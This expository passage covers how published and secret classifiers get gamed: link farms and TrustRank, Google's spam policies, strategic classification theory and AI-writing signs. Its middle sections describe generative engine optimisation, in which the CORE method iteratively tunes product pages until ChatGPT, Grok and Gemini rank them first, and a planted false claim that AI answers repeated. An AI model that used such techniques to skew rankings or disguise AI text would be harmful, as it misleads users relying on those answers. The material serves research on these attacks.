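The farm's 1,001 pages together score $1{,}001/N$, the same as 1,001 average pages, so the farm adds no PageRank overall. But the formula gives every page a small allowance, and the farm's links direct nearly half of the farm's total score to a single target page. If the target linked only to outside pages instead of back to the farm, the surfer would leave the farm and the target would score only $128/N$.

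In *Link Spam Alliances* (2005), Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina of Stanford proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. They also calculated how much a spammer gains by planting links outside the farm, such as on an unmoderated message board. If one of the 30 links on a page with a score of $3{,}000/N$ points to the target, the target gains about $306/N$. The spammer would need 667 more farm pages to add as much, which helps explain why spammers post links on other people's message boards.

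Two spammers with 1,000 pages each can raise their scores further by cooperating. Each replaces the links from their target to their farm pages with a link to the other's target. Both targets then score $851/N$, because the surfer moves back and forth between them and spends less time on the farm pages.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina considered whether publishing this analysis would help spammers, but said that in their experience spammers already used all of these techniques widely. Spammers had found the best structures by trial and error, or by copying one another, before anyone proved they were the best. But they knew that links affected ranking, which they could have learned from the 1998 paper, among other places.

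### Starting from trusted pages

A year earlier, the same two researchers and Jan Pedersen of Yahoo had proposed a defence in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004). It takes away the allowance that makes farms profitable. Only sites that a person has checked start with any score, and trust flows outward from them along links:

$$t(A)=(1-d)\,s(A)+d\left(\frac{t(T_1)}{C(T_1)}+\dots+\frac{t(T_n)}{C(T_n)}\right),$$

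where $s(A)$ is 1/178 for each of 178 vetted sites and zero for every other site. The method relies on good sites rarely linking to spam.

The 1,000 farm pages now start with no trust, so they have none to pass on. A spammer who plants a link on a trusted site can still use the farm's loop to raise the trust gained from that link to about 3.6 times its original amount, but a farm of 1,000 pages then does no better than a farm of one page.

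To find sites worth vetting, the researchers ranked 31 million sites from an August 2003 crawl by the AltaVista search engine according to how much of the web a reader could reach from each. Many of the top-ranked sites were spam, because some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large human-edited catalogue of websites. The researchers therefore kept only sites that appeared in a major web directory, inspected 1,250 of them and accepted 178, each run by an identifiable institution or company.

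They then sorted all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score. The first group contained 86 sites and the second 665. By the formula above, a spammer would have needed a farm of roughly 5,000 sites to reach the average score in the second group, and about 39,000 to reach the average in the first. Many spammers evidently managed something similar, since almost 20% of the usable sites sampled from the second group were spam. The figure was 50% in the ninth and tenth groups.

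When sites were ranked by TrustRank and divided into groups of the same sizes, the top five groups contained virtually no spam, and spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by seven groups on average. This is a strong result for 178 vetted sites, though one of the researchers judged the sample himself, after watching professionals at work. The method also puts new sites at a disadvantage. More than a third of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, and TrustRank gives an honest site without them the same score as an isolated link farm.

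The defender can keep the list of vetted sites private and replace it, a little like a cipher's key. But a spammer who knows how the researchers chose the sites can guess that links from government and university sites are worth having.

### From a formula to a policy

From the start, in 1998, Google combined PageRank with other signals, including the words in links, how close together the search terms appeared on a page, and the size of the type. People could work out some of these signals just by watching search results. From 2003, bloggers made George W. Bush's official biography the top result for "miserable failure" by linking to it with those words.

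Google made link spam easier by showing people PageRank scores. From 2000, its free browser toolbar displayed a rounded score, from 0 to 10, for each page the user visited. Link sellers could set prices by the score, and people building link farms could use it to check whether the farms were working. Google stopped displaying the score in 2016.

By 2011, Google had long since stopped explaining how it ranked pages. In February of that year it released an update, later known as Panda, against sites that mass-produced shallow articles to match popular searches. Google said the change noticeably affected 11.8% of American queries. When publishers asked what they should fix, it gave them 23 questions to ask themselves, such as whether they would trust the site with their credit card details. It declined to name the signals because it did not want people to game them.

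The Penguin update of April 2012 penalised sites that had bought or built links to themselves, and affected about 3.1% of English queries. It also created a new way to attack a competitor, by buying bad links to the competitor's site that could lower its rank. Google introduced a tool for disowning links that October, and in 2016 it said that Penguin would mostly ignore spam links instead of demoting the whole site.

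Google also pays thousands of quality raters to judge samples of its results, and since 2015 it has published their full guidelines. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* that Google uses the raters' scores to evaluate its systems. Raters don't move pages up or down. The guidelines can therefore describe quality as a person would recognise it, without revealing which measurable features the software uses as proxies for it.

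Publishers can also game a description of quality. Under the guidelines, raters should consider who wrote a page and what the author knows about the subject, so a site can hire an expert or invent one. Enough sites have invented experts that Google rewrote its rules on fake authors, according to *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026).

Google's policy on mass-produced pages is the clearest example of how its public rules have changed. Until 2024 Google prohibited "automatically generated content", a rule about how pages were made. Language models made fluent text almost free, and publishers could disguise it with light editing. In March 2024 Google replaced the rule with a ban on "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people, software or both write them.

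Google has never published a page count or publishing rate that triggers this policy. If it had set the threshold at 500 pages a month, some publishers would presumably have stopped at 499. But a program can't measure intent, so SpamBrain, Google's machine-learning system for detecting spam, has to infer it from features that Google keeps secret. As a result, a publisher with thousands of legitimate product pages can't tell how close they are to being flagged as spam.

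Rijo writes that Google notifies a site and lets it appeal when a human reviewer penalizes it, but sends no notice when SpamBrain demotes it. A penalized site can lose advertising income as well as its place in the results, so a false positive can be expensive.

One of the best-known cases became public in late November 2023, when the marketer Jake Ward boasted about an "SEO heist" (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting pages to rank higher). He had taken the list of pages on Exceljet, a spreadsheet tutorial site, and used AI to write about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a startup called Causal. He claimed 3.6 million visits. Causal's traffic fell from about 610,000 visits in early October to 190,000 by mid-December. Ward's post may have drawn Google's attention to the site, but some of the fall may have come before the post, since the first traffic figure is from almost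 two months earlier.

### The 2024 leak

In March 2024, documentation for one of Google's internal programming interfaces appeared on GitHub, a code-sharing website, apparently by accident. Two search consultants, Rand Fishkin and Mike King, publicised it that May. The documents list 14,014 attributes, pieces of information that Google's systems can store about pages, links, sites and clicks. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from information that might be outdated, incomplete or out of context.

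The leak revealed the names of many possible features, but not their weights or thresholds. It also didn't show which attributes affect ranking or which ones Google had stopped using. For example, the documents contain an attribute called "siteAuthority", but they don't show how Google calculates it or how much a higher value raises a page's ranking. SpamAssassin's score file, by contrast, gives the weight of every test.

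The documents were more damaging to Google's credibility. For years its representatives had denied using an overall authority score for websites and played down clicks as a ranking signal. The documents mention both, and testimony in the American antitrust case against Google had already described Navboost, a system that uses clicks. Honest site owners who believed the denials were worse informed than consultants who ignored them and ran their own experiments.

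It would be very hard to measure whether the leak led to more gaming. Google had introduced its new spam policies that March, and in May it began showing AI-written answers to all American users, so any change in the results could have had several causes.

### Did results get worse?

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina stated in *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005) that web spam had increased dramatically and was degrading search results. Of the 748 usable sites in the TrustRank researchers' AltaVista sample, 135 (18%) were spam. The researchers had drawn the same number of sites from each of several groups, each holding 5% of all PageRank, so spam sites probably held roughly 18% of the web's PageRank in 2003.

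Google's own figures suggest a recovery in 2024. Before its March update, Google projected a 40% reduction in low-quality, unoriginal content in its results, and afterwards it reported a 45% reduction. But Google decided what counted as low quality, and it had an interest in reporting a large reduction.

Independent evidence is less encouraging. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), by Janek Bevendorff and colleagues in Germany, tracked the results of 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Most of the reviews the search engines returned contained affiliate links, which pay the publisher when a reader buys something, though only a small share of product reviews on the web did. Pages with more affiliate links tended to have simpler text. Search engine updates noticeably reduced spam, but mostly only for a short time.

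Product reviews are among the most profitable pages to game, so these results are weak evidence about searches for a poem or a bus timetable. But they show that commercial publishers could rank well even though the ranking rules were unpublished. A publisher can see which pages rank highly and copy them. Search engines can't hide this information, because their service is to show people the ranked pages.

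### Answers written from retrieved pages

Many search engines still retrieve pages much as before, but now pass them to a language model that writes an answer and cites its sources. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "generative engine optimisation" (GEO) for altering a page to get more space in these answers.

They built an engine that fetched the top five Google results for a question and had GPT-3.5 write the answer. For 1,000 test questions, they picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in various ways, and compared the answers. Their main measure was the share of the answer's words in sentences that cited the page, with earlier sentences counting for more. If a source $c$ supports the sentences $S_c$ of an answer $S$, and $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$, the measure is

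$$\text{visibility}(c)=\frac{\sum_{s\in S_c}|s|\,e^{-\text{pos}(s)/|S|}}{\sum_{s\in S}|s|},$$

which they then scaled so that all the sources in an answer added up to 100%. In an answer of four equally long sentences, the first counts about twice as much as the last.

| Change to the page | Visibility | Compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | |
| Quotations added | 27.2 | +41% |
| Statistics added | 25.2 | +31% |
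| More fluent prose | 24.7 | +28% |
| Sources cited | 24.6 | +27% |
| Technical terms added | 22.7 | +18% |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3 | +10% |
| More keywords | 17.7 | −8% |

On Perplexity, a commercial engine, adding quotations raised visibility by about 21%. Adding statistics raised it by only 9% on the word measure, but by 37% on a second measure, in which GPT-3.5 judged how prominent and influential each source was. Keyword stuffing also raised visibility by 14% on the second measure, so whether the familiar advice that it no longer works is right depends on the measure used.

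Quotations and statistics are proxies for research, and a publisher who finds relevant figures improves the page. But in these experiments a language model added the material, and Aggarwal and colleagues write that their examples gained visibility without any substantial new information. In one page about robots in the workplace, the model added the phrase "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement".

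The gains also come at other sites' expense. When the researchers added citations to all five pages at once, Google's fifth-ranked page gained 115% and the first-ranked page lost 30%. They saw this as a chance for small publishers to compete with large ones, but it would help a spammer ranked fifth just as much.

These percentages describe a 2023 model and apply only to pages that the engine has already retrieved. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out that most research in this field keeps the set of retrieved pages fixed. This isolates the effect of the wording but leaves out retrieval, the step at which most pages are eliminated.

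### Tuning a page against live engines

A test on current systems suggests that probing now works better than fixed tips. For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands in obscure product categories and put six versions of each brand's product page online, with identical specifications and nearly identical prices. One version used plain template text, and the other five were each rewritten with a different GEO method. The researchers gave the addresses to ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Grok and Gemini and asked for a ranking.

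One method was the old tip of adding statistics. Another, called CORE, adds a passage to the product description, has a language model rank the competing products, and revises the passage until the product ranks higher. In the last phase, the researchers also gave CORE rankings from ChatGPT itself. The table shows how often three of the six versions came first, with the average rank in brackets.

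| Version | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 76% (1.7) | 68% (2.2) | 66% (2.0) |
| Statistics added | 10% (3.2) | 11% (3.3) | 5% (3.8) |
| Original | 3% (5.3) | 0% (5.8) | 10% (4.9) |

A version chosen at random would come first 17% of the time. The version with added statistics came first less often than that, but on average it still ranked well above the original. Adding statistics probably still helps, but has lost its value against competitors who have done more.

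CORE had an unfair advantage on ChatGPT because its final tuning used ChatGPT's rankings of the same products. But it succeeded nearly as often on Grok and Gemini without any feedback from them, so it seems to have found wording that raises a product's ranking on several models.

CORE's versions don't rank well with every model. When Kong and colleagues gave the same texts directly to Claude Sonnet 5.5, it ranked CORE's version first for under 3% of the brands and last or nearly last on average. It most often ranked the original first. A publisher who tunes a page for one engine may therefore rank lower on another. However, Claude had no web access in this test, so the result doesn't show how a search product built on it would behave.

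The figures also depend on how the researchers asked. ChatGPT chose CORE's version 94% of the time when its link came first and 74% when it came last. On Gemini, with equal prices, the rate was 83% with the links in random order but 24% and 29% in two opposite fixed orders. Order alone can hardly explain the gap, because a random order should give a rate between those two.

Even this test skipped retrieval, because it gave the engines the page addresses. The brands were also fictional, so the engines had no independent reviews or reputation to weigh against the descriptions. Wording would probably matter less for a well-known product.

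### Planted claims and self-ranking lists

Results are much easier to manipulate when few people have written about the topic, as a BBC journalist showed in February 2026. Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a made-up championship. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers repeated the claim. He didn't need a link farm or any probing, since no other page covered the question.

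In May, Google extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search. But Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, reports that a Cornell Tech paper shows why such a policy is hard to enforce at the source.

In the experiment with fictional brands, Kong and colleagues had a program compare the numbers in each rewritten description with the product's specifications. It flagged all 80 descriptions with added statistics, such as an invented 18% improvement in heat retention, but only one of the 80 whose wording CORE had tuned. When the researchers moved flagged pages to the bottom, CORE's share of first places on ChatGPT rose from 83% to 86% with equal prices.

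A more common tactic is the self-ranking list. A software company publishes an article on the best programs in its category and puts its own product first, hoping that AI answers will repeat the recommendation. Lily Ray, a search consultant, looked at Google's AI answers to 100 queries about business software and published her counts on 4 October 2026. Rijo reports that in 83% of the answers that cited such a list, Google left out the company that published it and recommended its rivals instead.

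Whether the tactic backfires depends on how often Google would have recommended these companies anyway. If a little-known firm would otherwise appear in 5% of answers, appearing in 17% is a large improvement. According to Rijo's headline, Ray also found that Google's AI Overviews cut citations of such lists by 38%. The drop is consistent with a deliberate response by Google, but it could also reflect changes in what companies publish. Ray's business includes helping sites recover from Google's penalties, so she benefits when companies worry about them.

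Ray describes the history of search optimisation as a cycle in which someone finds a tactic, others copy it, and the search engine eventually builds a system to stop it. Link farms went through this cycle, and self-ranking lists may be going through it now. In early October 2026 Google again made a standard public but not the test for it, telling publishers that checking AI-written text by hand before publication was "critical".

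The rule itself has changed more. PageRank's formula fitted on one line, and Google chose to publish it. A language model has no comparable list of features and weights for choosing between two product descriptions, so Google could not publish one. People can still learn which descriptions a model tends to pick by testing it, and they may be able to do this with a different model from the one they are trying to fool. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek's model and Grok each picked the same winner as ChatGPT for 66% of the brands, while a small model that runs on an ordinary computer did so for only 13%. Someone who pays for access to a good model can therefore test drafts privately, much as Cutwail's customers did with their copy of SpamAssassin, and the search engine will receive only the finished page.

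## What does theory say about publishing a classifier?

Strategic classification is the theory of classifiers when the people being classified can respond to the rule by spending money or effort to change their features. Its standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The paper opens with the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates strongly with success at school. Parents who hear about the rule can improve their child's chances by filling an attic with books that nobody will read.

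The model is a game in which the defender moves first and publishes a classifier $f$, with $f(x)=1$ for acceptance and $f(x)=0$ for rejection. Each subject starts with features $x$ and moves to the features $x'$ that maximise

$$f(x')-c(x,x'),$$

where $c(x,x')$ is the cost of the change. If acceptance is worth 1, subjects move only when the rule would reject them as they are and the cheapest acceptable features cost less than 1. (Hardt and colleagues write rejection as −1, so acceptance is worth 2 in their version, but this only changes the scale.) The defender wants verdicts that match what people deserved before they moved. The model therefore treats every change as gaming and leaves out improvement.

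### Where to set the threshold

Suppose people's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those who start at 0.6 or above deserve acceptance, and raising a score by 1 would take 5 units of effort. Nobody will spend more than 1 unit, so nobody can gain more than 0.2. If the threshold is published as 0.6, everyone who starts at 0.4 or above is accepted, and 20% of the verdicts are wrong.

A threshold of 0.8 admits exactly the right people. Someone who starts at 0.59 would have to spend 1.05 to reach it, which is more than acceptance is worth. But half of the qualified people now have to spend something to be accepted. Someone who starts at 0.7 spends 0.5, and someone just above 0.6 spends almost everything that acceptance is worth. The threshold is this high only because other people would game a lower one. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*,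 call this spending by qualified people the "cost of strategy".

The main theorem of Hardt and colleagues extends this solution to many features. It assumes that costs are "separable", which means that they have the form

$$c(x,x')=\max\{0,\;c_2(x')-c_1(x)\}.$$

In the simplest kind of separable cost, every set of features has a price, and a subject pays the difference between the new price and the old one. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. When costs are separable, the defender can do no better than to accept every set of features priced at or above some threshold. Anyone who can afford one set of features can afford every other set at the same price, so accepting one and rejecting another keeps nobody out.

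The best rule to publish therefore weights features by how hard they are to fake, even if easier ones predicted quality better before anyone gamed them. Suppose a mail filter looks at a sender's history, $h$, and a message's wording, $w$, and that improving history by one unit takes 5 units of effort while improving wording takes 0.01. The filter then scores the message as $5h+0.01w$, so wording hardly counts, even if it used to separate spam from legitimate mail well.

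The theorem also requires the defender to know the cost function and to have enough correctly labelled examples from before anyone gamed the rule. A fast algorithm then finds, with high probability, a classifier whose accuracy is within any chosen margin of the best that a published classifier can achieve. It tries possible thresholds on the examples and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors once everyone has responded to it. By the theorem's formula, about 1.75 million examples are enough to get within five percentage points of that best accuracy with 95% confidence, though this is a worst-case figure and far fewer may be enough in practice.

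For arbitrary cost functions, getting very close to the best accuracy is NP-hard, even if the defender knows the right verdict for everybody. The paper also gives an algorithm for the intermediate case where the cost is the minimum of several separable costs, such as when a subject can choose the least costly of a few ways to cheat. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of ways.

Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each feature and simulated the spammers' responses. Their classifier did better than a standard support vector machine even when there was only a little gaming and the cost estimates were partly wrong. This suggests the method can tolerate some error in the costs, but the experiment doesn't test whether real spammers respond as the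 model predicts.

### When changing a feature costs almost nothing

The theorem guarantees a result close to the best possible, but even the best possible result can be bad. In the example, the threshold has to be 0.6 plus the greatest distance anyone will move. If each unit of movement becomes easier, that distance grows until the threshold reaches the top of the scale.

| Cost per unit | Furthest move | Best published rule | Wrong verdicts |
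|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | Threshold of 0.8 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | Threshold of 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | Threshold of 1 | 10% |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | Threshold of 1, or reject everyone | 40% |
| Under 1.25 | Over 0.8 | Reject everyone | 40% |

When the cost reaches zero, every subject can have any features they like, so a published rule can only accept everybody or nobody.

Removing the scale's upper limit would preserve accuracy, but qualified people would gain almost nothing from passing. If raising a score costs 0.1 per unit, the threshold would have to be 10.6. Even the best-qualified person, who starts at 1, would then incur a cost of 0.96 to get something worth 1.

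A spammer facing a filter that scores words is usually near the bottom of this table. Adding "meeting" to a message takes no effort, and since a word is either present or absent, the filter's designer can't respond by requiring more of it. Changing other features hurts the spammer more. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, a spammer who removes the link to a malicious program loses most of the reason for sending the message. A published rule can therefore rely on the link, but not on the words around it.

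Spammers may also pay less than honest senders for the same change, since they can spread the cost over a million messages. The basic model rules this out because it assumes that a change costs the same for everyone with the same features. Suppose that in the example undeserving subjects pay only 1 per unit, while deserving ones still pay 5. A threshold of 0.8 now lets everybody in, including a spammer who starts at zero. Raising it further shuts out deserving people while the spammers still get through.

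### What subjects do when they have to guess

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because details of a classifier can leak and people can probe it to learn how it works. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when people infer the rule imperfectly. It mentions SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company whose secret formula volunteers tried to reverse-engineer using data donated by the public.

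In their model, the defender chooses a classifier $f$ and hides it. Subjects see some earlier cases with their verdicts, form an estimate $\hat f$, and change their features to satisfy the estimate. The "price of opacity" is the difference between two error rates:

$$\text{err}(f,\hat f)-\text{err}(f,f).$$

When a classifier is secret, subjects respond to their estimate of its rule. If this leads to a higher error rate than when they respond to the real rule, the defender would make fewer errors by publishing the same classifier.

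Small errors in people's estimate of the rule can have large effects. Suppose the defender in the example keeps the threshold of 0.8 secret and everyone believes it is 0.75. People who start between 0.6 and 0.75 raise their scores to 0.75, and those who start between 0.75 and 0.8 stay where they are because they think they already pass. The rule rejects both groups. The estimate gives the wrong verdict for only 5% of scores, but it leads to the rejection of half of the deserving people.

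The table compares several combinations, again at a cost of 5 per unit.

| Real threshold | What people believe | Who gets in | Wrong verdicts | Deserving people who pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, published | 0.8 | From 0.6 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8, secret | 0.75 | From 0.8 | 20% | 37.5% |
| 0.8, secret | 0.85 | From 0.65 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.6, published | 0.6 | From 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.6, secret | 0.55 | From 0.6 | 0% | 0% |
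| 0.6, secret | 0.65 | From 0.45 | 15% | 12.5% |

Secrecy does harm when the threshold is 0.8, whether people guess it too high or too low, although guessing too low is worse. Secrecy helps when the threshold is 0.6, because that threshold works best if people don't respond at all, while 0.8 only makes sense if they know about it and can respond.

Ghalme and colleagues proved that the price of opacity is positive if keeping the rule secret changes the final verdict for a share of the population that is more than twice the published classifier's error rate. Secrecy can't correct more errors than the published classifier makes, so if it changes more than twice that many verdicts, most of the changes must be new errors.

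They also proved that every subject whose verdict changes would be accepted if the rule were public and is rejected when it is secret. Whether secrecy helps the defender therefore depends on how many of these subjects deserved to be accepted.

In a simulation with a single, normally distributed feature, hiding the classifier raised its error rate by about 50 percentage points when subjects had seen very few cases. The increase levelled off at about 30 points after roughly 100 cases, even though subjects' estimates were almost perfect by then. Subjects change their feature only as much as they think they need to, so many stop right at the estimated threshold, and if that estimate is even slightly too low, they all fall just short.

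The researchers then simulated how applicants would respond to a classifier, using 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. The data included features such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries, and the researchers treated Prosper's risk scores as the truth. Secrecy raised the classifier's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few cases, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. With few cases, the secret classifier rejected about half of the creditworthy applicants it would have accepted if published.

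Prosper also had a social network, so the researchers could simulate what applicants would learn from their contacts. Applicants with few contacts had less to learn from. The lender would have approved one applicant on her real features, but it had rejected all but one of her contacts. She therefore overestimated what it required, changed her features, and was rejected.

These experiments take a classifier designed for fully informed subjects and compare publishing it with hiding it. A defender who plans to keep the rule secret would probably choose a different one, as the last rows of the table suggest. Ghalme and colleagues show that a defender who knows exactly how subjects will respond to each hidden rule can again learn a nearly optimal rule. They consider this assumption unrealistic, since a defender who hides the rule usually has to guess what subjects believe about it.

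### Publishing the odds

A defender can also publish a probability of acceptance for each score and accept at random with that probability. In the example, suppose the probability rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.5 to 1 at a score of 0.7. Raising a score by 0.01 in that range then adds 5 percentage points to the chance of acceptance. That increase is worth 0.05 and also costs 0.05, so nobody gains by changing their score.

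No one spends anything under this rule, but it gets 5% of verdicts wrong, whereas the threshold of 0.8 gets none wrong. Braverman and Garg measure a classifier's "efficiency" as its accuracy minus the amount its qualified subjects spend, averaged over the whole population. The probabilistic rule scores 0.95 and the best threshold scores 0.90.

Braverman and Garg proved that at least one of the most efficient classifiers gives nobody a reason to change their feature value, provided three conditions hold. There must be only one feature, lowering it must take no effort, and changing directly from one value to another must never take more effort than changing in steps. The result can fail if the defender gives less weight to subjects' effort than to accuracy.

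Randomizing decisions can also improve accuracy. Suppose half of the population has a score of 1, the other half has a score of 2, and only those at 2 deserve acceptance. Moving up takes 0.5 units of effort. Any fixed threshold gets half of the verdicts wrong, because everyone who needs to move finds it worthwhile. Accepting everyone at 2 and a random half of those at 1 gives nobody enough reason to move, so only a quarter of the verdicts are wrong.

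The method is much less useful against spam. When changing features takes no effort or money, everyone switches to the ones most likely to be accepted. In the model, each subject also gets only one attempt, but a spammer whose message has a 5% chance of getting through can send it to 20 people and expect one delivery.

Publishing the odds works only if the defender sticks to them. In the example, once people have stayed at their real scores, the defender is tempted to accept everyone at 0.6 or above, which would produce no errors. Braverman and Garg proved that this temptation always exists when a randomised classifier is more accurate than every fixed one. Subjects who expect the defender to abandon the published odds will start gaming again. The law may also forbid giving two identical applicants different answers.

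Adding noise to the features is an alternative, because limiting what defenders see is easier than making them ignore information they already have. In some of Braverman and Garg's examples, a fixed threshold was more accurate with noisy features than with exact ones.

### Revealing the draw

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, asked when a defender who picks a classifier at random should reveal the pick. In their model, subjects arrive one at a time, and each can switch to at most $\Delta$ other feature sets. An adversary decides who arrives next and already knows the probability that the defender will pick each classifier.

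In one version, subjects know only the probability of each classifier, and the defender draws one after they have moved. If switching is free, the adversary can force the defender to make at least $\Delta/2$ times as many errors as the best fixed classifier, where $\Delta$ is the number of possible switches. Ten possible switches therefore mean at least five times as many errors. If switching is not free, the lower bound falls to $\Delta/4$.

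In the other version, the defender draws first and shows the chosen classifier to the subject. Suppose there are $T$ subjects and $N$ candidate classifiers, every switch costs the same, and the adversary has fixed the order of subjects in advance. The number of errors beyond those of the best fixed classifier then grows no faster than

$$T^{2/3}(\ln N)^{1/3}.$$

For a million subjects and 100 classifiers, the limit is about 17,000 extra errors, or 1.7% of verdicts, before multiplying by a constant that the formula leaves out. The limit no longer depends on how many switches each subject has.

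Revealing the draw helps because it gives the defender some control over what subjects do. The defender occasionally announces a classifier that accepts everyone. A subject then has no reason to change their features, so the defender sees the real ones and can work out how each candidate classifier would have treated that subject. Ahmadi and colleagues explain that only the adversary who picks the subjects is hostile. The subjects respond predictably, and the defender benefits when they are well informed.

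A mail provider could hardly use this trick, because the model allows only one submission per turn, but spammers would respond to an announced amnesty by sending as much as they could.

### When the rule keeps changing

Many defenders change their rules often and reveal the current ones only later, if at all. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models subjects who know all the past classifiers but not the present one. These subjects respond to a weighted average of the past classifiers, in which each has $\gamma$ times the weight of the one after it.

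Suppose a university has long accepted applicants who took course A and then secretly switches to course B, because undeserving applicants have learned to fake A. Deserving applicants can take either course. With $\gamma=0.9$, course A keeps more than half of the weight in the average until the university has judged seven applicants under the new rule. The university therefore wrongly rejects the first seven deserving applicants, although its new rule is perfect. With $\gamma=0.99$, it rejects the first 69. It would have rejected none of them if it had announced the change.

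Shao and colleagues proved that hiding the current classifier can multiply the worst-case number of errors by a factor proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, unless there are few candidate classifiers. Secrecy can also make it harder for the defender to learn. Subjects may change their features because of an outdated belief about the rule, even when the current rule would reject them anyway, and the defender then can't tell what features they started with. If subjects remember only the latest rule, this can multiply the errors by the number of starting points that lead to the same features.

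Both results hold for defenders who don't randomise, and only when some candidate classifier would make no errors if everyone responded to it. They describe the worst case over all sequences of subjects, so they show that secrecy can lead to many more errors, but not that it usually does. The model also assumes that subjects know exactly which rules the defender used in the past, while most people outside Google know much less about its old ranking rules.

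### Applicants and opponents

Earlier models started from spam. *Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues, describes a game between a spammer and a naive Bayes filter. The spammer looks for the easiest changes that get a message past the filter, and the filter is designed to account for those changes. Hardt and colleagues group this with zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. They object that college admissions don't fit this pattern, because a good student and a good college both gain when the college admits the student.

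Revealing information can't help a defender in a zero-sum game, since the opponent can always ignore it. Suppose a spammer has two ways to disguise a message, and the defender has two filters that each catch one of them. The spammer always gets through if the defender announces which filter is running, but only half the time if the defender picks one at random and keeps the choice secret. Ahmadi and colleagues found the opposite result; the difference is that here the subject and the adversary are the same person.

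*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), by Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer, is closer to the later theory. As in the model of Hardt and colleagues, the defender commits first and the adversary then responds. According to Hardt and colleagues, the 2011 paper concentrates on linear classifiers and measures the cost of a change by the square of the distance moved. Small changes therefore have very low costs, since moving a third as far has only a ninth of the cost. Such costs aren't separable, so neither paper's results include the other's.

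A mail filter handles mail from both applicants and opponents. Spammers want their mail delivered and don't care about causing errors for their own sake, so they fit the game of Hardt and colleagues quite well. The case for secrecy depends on whose mail would get through if the rule were public. In the SpamAssassin test mentioned earlier, the filter flagged 0.6% of legitimate messages and almost 83% of spam, and only flagged messages could have gained from their senders' knowing the rule. What Ghalme and colleagues call the price of opacity would therefore probably be negative for this filter, meaning that secrecy would reduce its errors. The reduction is likely to be smaller than these percentages suggest, since much of the spam of that period never adapted to public rules.

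The original CAPTCHA design fits the theory of published classifiers well. Publishing the method does little harm as long as passing the test costs a program's owner more than an email account is worth.

Hidden scoring, as in reCAPTCHA v3, is more like the Prosper loan case. Some of the people it rejects would change their settings if they knew what mattered, but bots would adapt too. Nobody has published how many people and how many bots would benefit, so it is unknown whether hiding the scoring makes the classifier more or less accurate.

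Search closely resembles the repeated game that Shao and colleagues describe. Publishers respond to what they have learned from past updates, and many are honest businesses that would follow a clear rule if they had one. But search engines rank pages instead of comparing each with a fixed threshold. If every publisher pays to raise its page's score by 0.2, the order stays the same and they have all wasted their money. The theorems in this section don't cover such a contest, because in their models one subject's success doesn't reduce anyone else's chances.

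## Do public signs of AI writing stop working?

A writer can swap one word for another with almost no effort, so the theory of strategic classification predicts that a published rule about word choice won't work for long. Since 2024, people have been publishing such rules as lists of words and habits typical of chatbots.

The best-known list of signs of AI writing comes from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of Wikipedia editors. According to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors*, the group has tracked AI-generated text on the site since late 2023. It released the list as a Wikipedia advice page in August 2025. The signs include inflated claims of importance, opinions credited to unnamed experts, "serves as" where "is" would do, and passages with many words such as "pivotal" and "tapestry".

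According to the guide, these habits arise because a language model tends to produce the statistically most likely wording, so general praise replaces unusual facts. In the guide's example, "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". The praise is a sign of more serious problems, such as missing facts and unreliable sources. The guide therefore asks editors not to fix only the signs, because that "could just make detection harder".

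FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes an early version of Wikipedia's guide, which stated that the list was not a ban on any word or punctuation mark. Within weeks of the guide's release, Smith's *How to disguise your AI writing* (2025) recommended it to people who wanted to spot AI writing or hide their own.

### From guide to instruction

In January 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen (username blader) published *Humanizer*, an add-on for Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code. The open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms (2026) dates the project to 18 January. Humanizer is a file of instructions that the model reads before rewriting a text. An early version listed 24 patterns from the Wikipedia guide, each with an example of what to write instead. Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) describes the guide as the plugin's instruction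 manual.

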